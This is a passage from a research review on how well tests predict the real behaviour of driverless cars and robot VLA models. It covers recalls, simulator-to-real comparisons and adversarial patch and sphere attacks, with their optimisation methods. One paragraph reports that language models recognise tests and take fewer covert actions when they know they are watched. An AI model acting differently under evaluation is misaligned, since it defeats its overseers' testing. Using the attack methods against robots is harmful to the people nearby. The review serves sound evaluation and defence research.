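Few people had much to gain from fooling a driverless car in 2022, because there were few such cars. The absence of attacks in that period is weak evidence about what will happen when driverless cars are common. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies close off easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left.

Attacks may also happen without anybody recording them. Stickers on a stop sign look like vandalism, and a car that drives past the sign without a crash may leave no report. Suppose that a share $q$ of $n$ encounters are attacks and that each attack gets into the records with probability $d$. If the records contain none, the highest value of $q$ that is compatible with this at the usual 95% level is about

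$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

For a million encounters with every attack recorded, the upper limit is 3 attacks per million. If only 1% of attacks are recorded, the limit is 300 per million. No study cited here has estimated $d$, the fraction of attacks recorded, for road signs, so the absence of recorded attacks does not put a useful limit on the attack rate.

Still, the evidence supports testing cheap and obvious attacks first. Cones, projected images and stolen photographs all worked on systems in use. Researchers have demonstrated attacks with computed patches, but these sources contain no confirmed case of malicious use. Patches are still worth studying because they can expose a weakness before anybody exploits it, but a patch test is a poor estimate of current risk.

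### Failures without an attacker

Many conditions that testers leave out involve no attacker. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the fault. Vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

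The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. An existing feature kept the vehicles from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and direct the vehicle to move. Each part may well have passed when tested separately.

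Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September while monitoring its fleet, and finished updating the vehicles on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The form doesn't describe the tests before the release. Presumably they either left out this situation or missed the behaviour, since it reached the road.

The update did not end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring the district about software updates. Some of the five may have involved vehicles that had not yet received the update.

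That explanation can't apply to a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped correctly and the remote worker made the mistake, so even a perfect test of the software alone would have missed it.

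Another recall, in May 2026, concerned a much rarer condition, a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down for such a lane but not stop. On 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for years before a flood on a faster road exposed it.

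Waymo first kept its vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of such floods, which lowers $P(c)$ but leaves the error rate in a flood unchanged. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report. In the school bus and flood cases, the vehicles detected what was in front of them and then did the wrong thing, so a test of image recognition would not have revealed the fault.

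### Systems that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested, which would make them look safer in a test than in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the ability to distinguish tests from use is increasingly common. There seems to be no published evidence of this kind for robots.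 A VLA model could in principle learn to respond to the differences between images from a simulator and images from a kitchen. But a robot's test score can mislead even if the robot doesn't recognize the test, as it did for the navigation programs that learned to slide along simulated walls.

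## Simulated tests of robots compared with real trials

Developers usually report a VLA model's abilities as its success rate in a simulator, most often on tasks from a suite called LIBERO. In a typical task, a simulated arm opens a drawer or puts a bowl on a plate. Many recent models succeed in more than 90% of rollouts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training tasks with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements, much as a navigation program can score well by sliding along simulated walls.

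### Small changes to familiar tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models on them. The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts for five of the models (π0 and π0-FAST are related models from the company Physical Intelligence):

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
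|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in scores from 95% to below 30%, holds for only some models. Six of the ten scored below 30% when the camera was moved, and three did when the arm started in a different pose. π0-FAST had the lowest score in the table on the unchanged tasks but the highest with a moved camera, so anyone choosing a model by its standard score would have passed it over.

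Reworded instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 points on average, less than most of the other changes did. Fei and colleagues attribute this to models ignoring their instructions rather than understanding the new wording. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and models tended to go for the original object.

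Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. In one example, the arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing they had removed from the scene, and in another it followed nearly the same path when the instruction was "xxx". They tested OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5, and report that performance collapses to 0.0% in their modified tasks. That claim is too broad, because π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts in one suite when objects were moved, although OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

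Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of changes in *LIBERO-MOR*. They applied 22 perturbations, from blurred images to delayed commands, each at three strengths, to seven models. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbations and from 40% to 63% with them. The models' order changed little, although Chen and colleagues stress that it changed. The top two and bottom two kept their places, and only CogACT moved up, from fifth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0.88. On the unperturbed tasks, the two models that CogACT overtook had beaten it by one percentage point, or two rollouts in 200.

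Their data give better support to the claim that models with the same standard score can differ a lot under perturbation. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of unperturbed rollouts, but GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 57% of perturbed ones and AVA-VLA in 50%.

The strength of a perturbation can matter as much as its kind. π0.5 kept 67% of its unperturbed success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three strengths. A suite with only mild blur would have rated the two models as equally robust to blur. The exact form of a perturbation matters too. OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with reworded instructions in both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR, but adding a distracting clause to the instruction reduced its success to 0.4% of the unperturbed rate. Both are language perturbations, so a single score for "language" would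 depend mostly on which of them the tester included.

The overall score in LIBERO-MOR gives equal weight to all 22 perturbations, ten of which concern vision. Like the average over 20 conditions in the vase experiment, it therefore includes an unintended assumption about how often a robot meets each condition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with frequent communication delays would need a different weighting.

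Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) cite average success rates of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt in *Is Success All You Need?*. But VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus, so its score there is no longer an independent check. The same could happen with any perturbed suite once developers optimize for it.

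### Combined changes and changes during a task

Real surroundings can differ from the training data in several ways at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under three selected combinations of perturbations. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of perturbation to 2.9 with three. Training on single perturbations gave only limited protection. Retraining π0.5 on data from LIBERO-Plus raised its score under one combination by 10.9 points, while retraining it on data chosen to address its weaknesses raised the score by 31.8.

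Xiao and colleagues also report that SimpleVLA-RL, with a published success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% on their own tasks. These tasks were new to the model, so the comparison shows how poorly a score on familiar tasks predicts performance on unfamiliar ones, not that the 99.1% was wrong.

Most of these suites change the scene before the robot starts to move. To find out what difference this makes, Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows five instructions in a row. Each case has three runs. The scene stays unchanged in the base run ($B$). It has already changed when the affected instruction begins in the second run ($P$), and it changes while the arm is moving in the third ($M$). If $\bar Y$ is the share of cases in which the robot completes that instruction, the total effect of a mid-task change splits into two parts:

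$$\bar Y_M - \bar Y_B = (\bar Y_P - \bar Y_B) + (\bar Y_M - \bar Y_P).$$

A change can affect a robot's performance both because the robot must work in an altered scene and because of when the change happens. Across ten policies, changes to what the robot sees, such as a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 percentage points less when they came in mid-movement than when they were there from the start. For changes to the scene or the robot, such as a moved object or a push on the arm, timing had no detectable effect. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm to where it had been at the start of the instruction, the advantage of mid-movement changes disappeared, which suggests that it came from progress made before the change.

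Even when policies completed the affected instruction despite the change, they were 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one. A test that changes the scene at the start and stops after one task can therefore overstate the harm from a knocked camera and miss some of the later harm. The evidence is fairly strong for simulated robots, because Pakdamansavoji fixed the hypotheses before running the 1,526 cases per policy behind the main results.

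A success rate can also hide mistakes the robot made before it succeeded. In one example, after Higham and colleagues moved the camera, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. LIBERO counts that as a success, but a real glass bowl might have broken when it fell.

These results all come from simulators. They show that LIBERO scores fall in altered versions of LIBERO, but not how well the scores predict performance on a real robot. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared LIBERO scores with trials on real arms. They retrained four VLA models on LIBERO's demonstrations and ran 4,500 simulated rollouts with each. Nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. In this comparison, LIBERO scores predicted neither how well the models performed on real arms nor how they ranked.

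### Three simulators and one set of real trials

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tests more directly whether simulators predict how perturbations affect a real robot. The researchers compared three simulators: SIMPLER (built by Li and colleagues), VLA-Arena and REALM. They set up nine tabletop tasks on a real arm, such as putting a banana in a box, and matched them as closely as they could in each simulator, though SIMPLER covered only seven. The five policies tested were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T, N1.6 and N1.7.

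The team used four kinds of perturbation. Vision perturbations changed blur, contrast or lighting; layout perturbations moved objects; and language perturbations altered the instruction. The fourth kind replaced the object the robot had to handle with an unfamiliar one. The team ran 20 rollouts in simulation and 5 on the real robot for each combination of policy, task and perturbation. In total, the study included 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones.

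The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the five policies and the real ranking, with the average MMRV (for which lower is better) in the last column:

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
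| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

VLA-Arena's average of 0.575 is a poor summary of its results. Its ranking of policies was perfect under language perturbations but no better than random under vision perturbations. In the vision test, it ranked GR00T N1.7, the best policy on the real robot, fourth and π0-FAST, the worst, second. A developer who knew only the average couldn't tell which of its rankings to trust.

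The averages also exaggerate the differences between simulators for anyone who only wants to pick the best policy. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked π0.5 first under all four perturbations, and it was first in real trials under three of them. SIMPLER correctly identified the best policy under two of its three perturbations.

Little of REALM's high average comes from predicting the specific effects of each perturbation. It ranked the policies the same way under vision, language and new objects, and swapped one pair under layout. A simulator that returned the same ranking every time would have averaged 0.65. The real ranking changed more, so REALM seems to have captured the policies' overall quality better than their particular weaknesses.

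### What five policies and five rollouts can show

There are 120 ways to rank five policies. Of these, 14 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ranking, so a random ranking would match or exceed REALM's result for new objects about 12% of the time. Four perturbations add less evidence than four separate studies would, because all four use the same policies.

The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had 45 real rollouts per perturbation, five on each of nine tasks. If a policy's true success rate were 50%, the rate measured over 45 rollouts could easily fall anywhere between 35% and 65%. Under layout perturbations, REALM's only ranking error was to swap π0 and GR00T N1.7. Its MMRV of 0.008 there implies that their real success rates differed by 0.02, or about one rollout in 45. If the team repeated the real trials, those two policies might well change places, and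 the simulated ranking would then match the real one.

Larger ranking errors are harder to explain by chance. MMRV was 0.188 for VLA-Arena under vision perturbations and 0.226 for SIMPLER under language perturbations, so both simulators reversed the order of policies whose measured success rates were far apart. *A Practical Recipe* is good evidence that a simulator can rank policies badly, but much weaker evidence that REALM is better than VLA-Arena, and it warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

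### Errors in both directions

The study also compared sensitivity profiles, using the normalised measure in which the least damaging perturbation gets 0 and the most damaging gets 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

| Perturbation | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
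| Language | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| New objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | not tested |

Changes of lighting and blur were almost always the least harmful of the four perturbations on the real robot, but they looked serious in SIMPLER (0.540 in simulation against 0.008 in reality). A developer who relied on SIMPLER might spend months making a policy robust to lighting when it had worse problems elsewhere. In VLA-Arena, new objects looked like a mild problem (0.297 against 1.000), although they did the most damage to every policy in reality. This error is more dangerous, because a developer could conclude that the robot is ready for objects it has never seen. REALM ranked the four perturbations correctly but made language look about twice as important as it was.

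Because these numbers are normalised, they don't give the size of any loss. SIMPLER's column is also not fully comparable with the real one, because it covers three perturbations instead of four. SIMPLER probably understated the effect of moving objects. Its value for layout is 0.670 and the real value is 0.679, but without the new-object perturbation in the real data, layout would be the most damaging perturbation for most policies and its real value would rise towards 1. The comparison for vision would hardly change, because the real value would stay close to zero.

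The team used each simulator's own set of new objects because they couldn't make the shapes and materials match across simulators. VLA-Arena's low value may therefore mean that its objects were easy, rather than that its graphics or physics were wrong. The result is equally misleading for VLA-Arena's users in both cases, but the remedy would be different. REALM's good match for layout also depends on a change the team made before running the comparison. Its original layout test altered only the things around the object to be handled and left that object in place.

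The team did not move the camera or change the arm's starting pose, the two changes that hurt performance most in LIBERO-Plus, so the real trials can't confirm or refute those results. The trials do match LIBERO-PRO's finding that changing the positions of objects causes serious problems, and LIBERO-Plus's finding that rewording an instruction usually doesn't.

### Simulators built from real scenes

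Simulators that copy a particular place achieve higher correlations. Two examples are PolaRiS, from Jain and colleagues, and the simulator described in *GSWorld*, by Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025). Both start from pictures of the robot and its surroundings and use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as very many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the pictures. A computer can then draw the scene from any angle, while a physics engine calculates how objects move and collide.

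These comparisons with real robots differ in what they checked:

| Study | Policies | Real rollouts per policy | Conditions | Aspects compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 5 per task and perturbation | Perturbed | Order and profile |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 20 per scene | Normal | Order |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two designs, trained in several ways | 10 per task | Normal | Level and order |

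None of the three tested an optimised attack such as an adversarial patch.

A PolaRiS user films a real scene for two to five minutes, and the software turns the film into a simulated scene in less than an hour. A separate program generates the movable objects from photographs. Jain and colleagues copied six real scenes and compared four VLA models' scores in the simulated scenes with their scores in the real ones. The average Pearson correlation was 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. Scores in PolaRiS also correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots.

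With only four policies, a single high correlation is weak evidence. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of $r$ from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, and $r$ would be 0.81 or more about one time in ten. Six such results are much more convincing, even though the same four models appear in each. PolaRiS evidently separates good models from bad ones under normal conditions.

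Jain and colleagues go further and say that PolaRiS can estimate performance in a specific place. To support this, they would have to show that a model does worse in reality in the same scenes where it does worse in simulation. A high correlation within each scene is not enough, because if one model is better than the others everywhere, a simulator that reproduces only this general difference will do well in all six scenes. They also describe a high correlation together with a low MMRV as a sign of good calibration, although neither measure detects a constant bias.

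An experiment with PolaRiS helps show how much realistic graphics matter, which the three-simulator study left open. *A Practical Recipe* concludes that a simulator's general fidelity matters more than an exact match between objects. Replacing the banana in REALM with five other foods, including a carrot and a cucumber, did not change the order of the policies. But this was one task with objects of similar shape, and the result does not show that fidelity explains why REALM did better than the other two simulators, which also use different physics engines from REALM's.

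Jain and colleagues kept the scenes and changed only how the computer drew them, for example by removing the textures. Every version correlated reasonably well with the real trials, as long as the models had first been trained on images of the same kind. The most realistic version correlated best, so realistic graphics seem to help, but a simulation can rank models usefully without them.

According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER can't show the view from a camera on a robot's moving wrist because its background is a fixed photograph. Most current VLA models use a wrist camera, and in LIBERO-Plus the version of OpenVLA-OFT without one lost far more performance when the main camera moved. The missing wrist view may partly explain SIMPLER's poor correlations with real trials.

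Some researchers replace the physics engine with a learned world model, a network trained on video to predict what the cameras will show after each action. Jain and colleagues tested one such model, Ctrl-World, by having people score the videos it produced. The videos often contained invented details when the robot touched an object. The resulting rankings were poor even under normal conditions, with an MMRV of 0.22, about as bad as SIMPLER's under language perturbations. However, the team tested only one openly available model and has a competing method, and it mentions that other studies had promising results in narrower settings.

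### A bias that changes direction

GSWorld provides the clearest evidence about level. Jiang and colleagues tested policies on four tasks, such as stacking two cans, in simulation and on a real arm. They gave half credit for partial success. Some policies had learned only from real demonstrations, others only from demonstrations in GSWorld. For one group of the latter, Jiang and colleagues used a method called DAgger: they let the policy fail in the simulator, added demonstrations of how to recover from the failures, and retrained it. The table gives average scores in percent:

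| Policy | Real | Simulated | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained on real data | 50.0 | 41.0 | −9.0 |
| π0, trained on real data | 55.0 | 43.5 | −11.5 |
| Trained in GSWorld, first round | 30.0 | 35.0 | +5.0 |
| Trained in GSWorld, fifth round, with DAgger | 63.75 | 75.0 | +11.25 |

GSWorld scored the policies trained on real data lower than real trials did, and the ones trained in simulation higher. With only ten real trials per task, any one of these differences could be chance, but the consistent pattern is less likely to be. For policies trained on real data, the simulated score was lower in all eight combinations of policy and task. For policies trained in GSWorld, the average simulated score was higher in every round. A likely reason is that each policy does best with the kind of images it learned from.

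A fixed correction can't remove an error like this. A developer who had tested only the first two policies might add 10 points to every simulated score. That would work well for those two but raise the estimate for the last policy to 85%, when its real score was about 64%.

The overestimate also grew from 5 to 11 points over the five rounds of DAgger. The policy may have been learning to recover from failures that occur only in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues' main conclusion about the method still holds, because DAgger also beat ordinary training on the real robot. But in the last round, its advantage was 15 points in simulation and less than 9 in reality.

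On whether simulation ranks policies in the same order as real trials, Jiang and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and real success. They deliberately included both good and bad policies, which is a sensible first check but makes a high correlation easier to reach. Only a very poor simulator would confuse a policy that has barely learned the task with one that usually succeeds. Developers more often have to choose between policies of similar quality.

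### Practice in the simulator before the test

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the images look unfamiliar. Several teams therefore also train the policy on simulated demonstrations before testing it. For PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues used about 350 demonstrations from 15 simulated scenes, none of which appeared in the test. Without this training, simulated results correlated too weakly with real ones to rank the models accurately. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation considerably, but too many lowered it again.

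*A Practical Recipe* reports the same pattern for REALM. After practice, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the average error in the sensitivity profiles fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose that number using the same real trials that they used to measure the improvement. Somebody with a new robot and no real trials wouldn't know how many demonstrations to use.

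With 20 demonstrations per task, the ranking of the policies was still reasonable, but their sensitivity profiles matched reality less well than with no practice. A developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the poorer match. The team suspects that the policies memorised the simulated tasks and so became less sensitive to changes such as reworded instructions, much like the models that ignored their instructions in LIBERO. Jain and colleagues did not compare profiles, so it is unknown whether practice in PolaRiS has the same effect.

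## Attacks on robots in simulation and on real arms

Attacks on VLA models only partly repeat the pattern found with road signs. In the first study to test such an attack on a real arm, a patch that made every simulated rollout fail succeeded in about 43% of real trials. Two experiments published in 2026 found a much smaller drop in the attack's success rate, or none. All three took place on laboratory benches, where a patch or object is easier to keep in clear view than on a road.

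### What the attacks target

A VLA model's image encoder converts each small square of a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A language encoder does the same for each word of the instruction, and a larger network uses both sets of embeddings to choose the robot's movements. An attacker can target any of these stages.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, aimed at the image encoder and at the match between image and instruction. Let $p_i$ be the normal embedding of image square $i$, $p'_i$ its embedding when the patch is in the image, and $w_j$ the embedding of word $j$. With $N$ squares and $M$ words, one part of their method looks for the patch that maximises

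$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|.$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the sum measures how much the patch changes the link between each part of the image and each word. The method also pushes the image embeddings away from their normal values, because some VLA models are poor at linking images to words even without the patch. The attacker needs a copy of the encoders but not of the network that chooses the movements.

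The first systematic study of such attacks, by Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, aimed at the movements themselves and used full access to OpenVLA. For each direction of movement, its main attack drives the command towards whichever end of the permitted range is further from the correct command. The study scores the model's output by the normalised action discrepancy,

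$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{d_i}{d_i^{\max}},$$

where $I$ is the number of directions attacked, $d_i$ is the error in direction $i$ and $d_i^{\max}$ is the largest error possible there.

Like a detector's missed frames, the discrepancy measures the model's output, and it can be a poor guide to what the robot does. Two attacks on the same three directions had almost the same discrepancy, 27.7% and 26.9%, but the first made every simulated task fail and the second made 70.7% fail.

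Attackers can also change the robot's instructions. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested altered instructions, altered images and both together on OpenVLA in LIBERO. It reports failure rates above 60% in every category, but three of its five gradient-based changes to the instruction averaged only 40% to 56%.

### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Whether a wrong movement matters depends on what the robot does next. Suppose that a patch pushes the gripper $b$ millimetres off course at every step, and that the policy's reaction multiplies the existing error $e_t$ by $\lambda$:

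$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + b.$$

If the policy corrects part of the error each time, $\lambda$ is below 1 and the error levels off at $b/(1-\lambda)$. With $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, that is 10 millimetres, which might not matter for picking up a bowl but would for pressing a small button. If the arm has strayed into positions unlike its training data, its reaction may make things worse. With $\lambda=1.05$, the error passes 200 millimetres after 50 steps. (These numbers are invented.)

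In simulations reported in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an older attack briefly pushed the robot arm off course, and the arm usually recovered. The paper's new patch pulled the arm off course again each time it started to correct its course. In short tasks with tightly constrained movements, the policy often corrected small errors before the end, but in long tasks errors accumulated until time ran out.

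A working patch changes where the arm goes, and so what its camera sees next. An attacker who designs a patch only from recordings of normal rollouts may therefore optimize it for scenes that never occur. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) recomputes the movements the attacker wants at the positions the arm reaches under the current patch. On a real SO-101 arm told to pick up a toy bee, the printed patch made the arm pick up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. An attack without this step succeeded in 4 of 15. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. Even 4 successes is a lot, though, because the attack had to produce one particular wrong action, and freezing the arm or making it miss would not have counted.

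### The first result on a real arm

Taowen Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials on a UR10e industrial arm with a fixed webcam. The tasks were grasping, placing and manipulating objects. They report an attack success rate of just over 43%, compared with 100% in simulation.

The patch's share of the 43% depends on how often the arm would have failed anyway. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of their LIBERO rollouts without a patch. If it failed as often on the arm without a patch, the patch would account for only about 20 points. OpenVLA may well fail more often on real arms, since it failed in 28% and 42% of unattacked trials on two tasks in the later study by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues.

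The 2024 study reports failure rates of up to 100% in its "physical" setting, but that setting is simulated. The researchers computed patches from photographs of real robots and digitally pasted them into LIBERO's simulated images. Only the 43% figure comes from a physical test. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) also uses LIBERO to test patches computed from real images. Such tests can show that a patch still works in a different scene, but they don't include printing the patch or photographing it.

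### A textured sphere

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, came closer to a paired test, with the same object and the same tasks in a simulator and on a real robot. Their object is a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres and a computed texture. They attacked two VLA models, π0 and RDT, without looking inside either. To improve the texture $P$, they changed every pixel value slightly up or down at random, ran the task with that change and with its opposite, and compared the results:

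$$\nabla_P \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(P+c\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}.$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the random directions (each +1 or −1), $c$ is the size of the change and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. An attacker who can run the model many times in a simulator therefore doesn't need its weights. The optimisation took about a week on one graphics processor.

Across 13 simulated tasks, the sphere lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the scene was tidy or cluttered. The robots lost roughly half of their successes in tidy scenes but nearly all of them in cluttered scenes, where their success rate fell from about a third to 2%.

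The team then 3D-printed the sphere and ran five of the tasks on a two-armed Aloha robot. They give a transfer rate of 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0, which they describe as the share of the attack's effect that survives the move from simulation. If $C_k$ is the success rate on task $k$ without the sphere and $A_k$ the rate with it, the following formula reproduces their figures:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{C_k^{\text{real}}-A_k^{\text{real}}}{C_k^{\text{sim}}-A_k^{\text{sim}}}.$$

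The simulated rates in the formula are those for tidy scenes. For RDT and the task of grabbing a roller, the real drop was 32 points and the simulated one 39, which gives 82.1%. At one point the paper says that real success rates "dropped by" 81.4% and 82.2%, but the actual drops were 25.6 and 31.8 points. The table averages the five tasks:

| Model and test | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
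|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, real | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0, simulated | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0, real | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

The last column, which the paper doesn't report, shows that the sphere spoiled at least as large a share of the real successes as of the simulated ones. This suggests that the attack was no weaker in reality. The transfer rate was only 81% because the robots did worse in reality even without the sphere, so they had fewer successes to lose.

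The data behind these numbers are hard to judge. The paper doesn't give the number of real trials. Rates such as 23% and 28% rule out 10 or 20 trials per task, but readers can't infer more than that. The ten transfer rates, one for each model and task, are also surprisingly similar, all between 79% and 84%. Even with 100 independent trials per condition, chance alone would typically move each rate by 13 to 26 points. The paper doesn't explain why the rates vary so little, so their exact values deserve little weight until somebody repeats the experiment.

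Yang and colleagues also have no results for a plain sphere. An unfamiliar ball on the table might distract a policy whatever its texture.

### A printed patch

The experiment by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues is easier to interpret. They assumed an attacker who can use information from inside the model but sees only the first few seconds of a rollout (up to 40 camera frames) and must then leave one fixed patch in place. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square, mounted it on a stand facing an overhead camera, and had OpenVLA control a ROKAE arm. In 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

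Chance can't explain this. For the first task, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 45 to 75 points.

Comparing these results with the simulated ones is harder because the real tasks weren't copies of the LIBERO tasks. In LIBERO, the patch had an average attack success rate of 81%, which the paper defines as the share of all rollouts that fail. By that definition, the real-arm figures are 88% and 92%. But one of the paper's comparison attacks has a rate of only 12% on LIBERO's long tasks, where other teams found that OpenVLA fails nearly half the time with no attack. The team may therefore have counted only rollouts that succeed without the patch, in which case the real-arm figures would be 83% and 86%. Under either definition, the patch did no worse on the arm than in the simulator.

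What the arm would have done with a blank card in the same place is unknown, because the real test had no such control. Simulated tests suggest that it matters. The table gives average failure rates in percent:

| Study | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | 23.5 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | 23.5 | 39.5 | 100 |

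The third study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), makes patches that look more like ordinary pictures. An unoptimised patch raised the failure rate by 5 to 21 percentage points. The difference from Taowen Wang and colleagues' result may come from where each team put the patch, since Wang's team avoided covering objects or the robot. A blank card would have to do far more damage than this to explain a drop of 60 points on a real arm, so the pattern probably caused most of that drop.

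### Why the loss was small

The printed patch faced the camera at a nearly constant distance and stayed in view for the whole rollout. A car approaching a sign or a drone over the desert has a less steady view of a patch. The difference between the robot and road results therefore reflects the test conditions as much as the models.

The sphere had to work from more than one direction because the Aloha robot has a camera overhead and one on each wrist. In simulation, it lowered the two models' scores by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see it, but by only 14 to 19 when just one could. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) also uses solid objects, but against an older type of camera-controlled policy. It reports that the attack was only slightly less effective in reality than in simulation, and attributes the difference to lighting, shadows and printing.

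Papers that test only in LIBERO can avoid the problem of several cameras by editing each camera's image separately, which no real attacker could do. Xu and colleagues did this to two models that also use a wrist camera, pasting a separate patch into each image. No single printed patch would produce those two images. The models still failed less often than the single-camera OpenVLA, in 65% (OpenVLA-OFT) and 46% (π0) of rollouts instead of 100%. These results are weak evidence of how a real patch would perform. It could be less effective because it has to suit both views, or more effective because the attacker could choose a better place for it.

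### Patterns that resemble a robot arm

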